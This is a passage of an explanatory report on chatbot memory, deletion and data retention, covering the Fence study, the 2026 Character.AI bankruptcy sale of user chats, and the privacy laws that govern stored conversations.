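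Many struggled to act on their regret. Some searched long lists of memories for the right entry, and others did nothing because they did not know what would work. Some deleted the information but still wondered whether it was "truly gone". Xu and colleagues recruited only people who had wanted a chatbot to forget something, so their study cannot measure how common that wish is or how many users ever review what a chatbot has stored about them. A participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) wanted independent proof that a company had deleted conversations as promised, which an ordinary settings page cannot provide.

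How much deleting a conversation removes depends on the memory design. Suppose the user whose sister was having an operation regrets mentioning it and deletes Monday's conversation. With a stateless chatbot, this removes the only copy apart from the company's logs and backups. With appended summaries, Monday's note survives unless the app deletes that too. When OpenAI introduced saved memories in 2024, for instance, deleting a chat left any memories taken from it in place. Removing the information from a rewritten profile is harder, because the profile merges many conversations and may not show where each detail came from. If the app searches old transcripts, it has to delete Monday's passages and their embeddings along with the conversation.

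Even then, the operation may still be in the record. If the chatbot asked about it on Thursday and she answered, Thursday's conversation also contains it. When memory works as intended, each follow-up can create another copy, so a detail the chatbot has followed up for months is the hardest to remove.

Temporary chats avoid this problem only for people who anticipate it, since they have to choose one before they start. Xu and colleagues built Fence, an alternative that lets users choose categories in advance, such as health or romantic relationships. When a conversation touches on one of these, Fence keeps the whole conversation out of memory and, by default, deletes it after 24 hours. Fifteen people who tried it found it easier to use and more trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. They used it for less than an hour with invented scenarios, so they had little chance to wish the chatbot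 remembered something Fence had excluded. A person who protected every category would have a companion that remembered almost nothing between conversations.

### The logs behind a forgetful chatbot

In the simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, the version without memory resembled a product that appears not to retain conversations while its company keeps notes on them. Those notes still revealed an average of 53.3 per cent of users' attributes. Stopping the chatbot from reading the notes reduced leakage by six percentage points, while deleting them would have removed the record. For someone worried about a breach or a sale, how long the company keeps conversations matters more than whether the chatbot appears to remember them.

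A company may also have to keep conversations longer than it promised. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others. The order stood until September. If a user deleted a chat that summer, it would have disappeared from their screen, but OpenAI would still have had a copy.

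Character.AI shows how much a chatbot's recall can differ from what its company stores. Users complained that characters forgot names and events, but the company stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The stored chats came up for sale in October 2026.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license all or most of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Thirty-nine states, Washington, D.C., and the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on whether and how the company could sell user data. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the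 company argued its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, and that on 30 October the judge encouraged it to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

The states had also set nine conditions for handling the data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page form that the company gave bidders. On 16 November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition signed a contract to buy the platform for $10 million. The deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent from users (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026).

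The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C. then asked the court to reject the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises their case from a press release by California's attorney general. The data covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Each chat was linked to a user's profile, and the records included IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Some users, including minors, had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors. The attorneys general also quoted the privacy policy, in which the company had told users that it did not sell personal information. They had little information for judging the buyer, because the only disclosed bidder had been set up a day before the company picked it, according to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never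 sell’ data, AGs say* (2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company put the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. It said the platform would keep running and the new owner was committed to upholding its safety standards. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part of the bid at $24.7 million. That is a little over a dollar per US account, and it also pays for the brand, the apps and the AI models. The sale still needed the court's approval in early December.

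Deleting the archive would protect users' privacy, but it could also end relationships that some of them value, as the closure of Soulmate did. A buyer that receives the chats can at least keep the characters going. If the company asked each user for consent, it could transfer the conversations of people who wanted to continue and delete everyone else's. That would shrink the archive, and perhaps the sale price, because many former users would never reply.

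### What the law requires

The dispute about Character.AI's privacy policy matters because of section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code. Under that section, a bankrupt company whose policy promised not to pass personal information to outsiders can sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the court approves it after an ombudsman has been appointed and a hearing held. A promise not to "sell" data may protect users less than they expect. California's Consumer Privacy Act, for example, does not count customer data transferred in a takeover as sold, provided the buyer follows the Act's rules.

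The first state laws on companion chatbots do little about stored conversations. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. As enacted, neither limits how long a company may keep chats or gives users a specific right to have a companion forget something. More state laws on chatbot safety take effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorneys general say the Character.AI sale could violate them, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026).

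Retention and deletion therefore fall mainly under general privacy law. California's Act requires the businesses it covers to say how long they intend to keep each kind of personal information, or how they decide, and to keep it no longer than is reasonably necessary. Residents can ask businesses to delete information collected from them. This right clearly covers what a user typed, but whether it covers traits that a chatbot inferred is more debatable. Federal rules forbid companies to keep children's data indefinitely, but they apply only to children under 13, so a 15-year-old who confided in a therapist chatbot on Character.AI would have to rely on state law.

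Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. Article 9 forbids processing data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Article 15 gives people the right to a copy of their data, which is how participants in the study by Dash and colleagues obtained their ChatGPT histories. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include data needed for legal claims. These rights cover a chatbot's summary or profile of a user as well as the transcript, as long as it relates to an identifiable person. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's parent company €5 million, partly for failing to identify a legal basis for processing users' data.

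The GDPR sets no fixed time limit for keeping conversations, so how long a company can keep them depends on what the chatbot is for. The maker of a companion app with full-history memory can argue that it needs old conversations because its users want to be remembered. A company with a stateless chatbot has a weaker reason to keep conversations once it has dealt with any safety issues and technical faults.

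Article 20 also lets people get the data they have provided in a machine-readable form and take it to another service. Someone who stays with a companion mainly to avoid losing a long history could use this right to leave with her side of the conversations. She might not be able to take the profile the company wrote about her, because the right covers what she provided, not what the company inferred.
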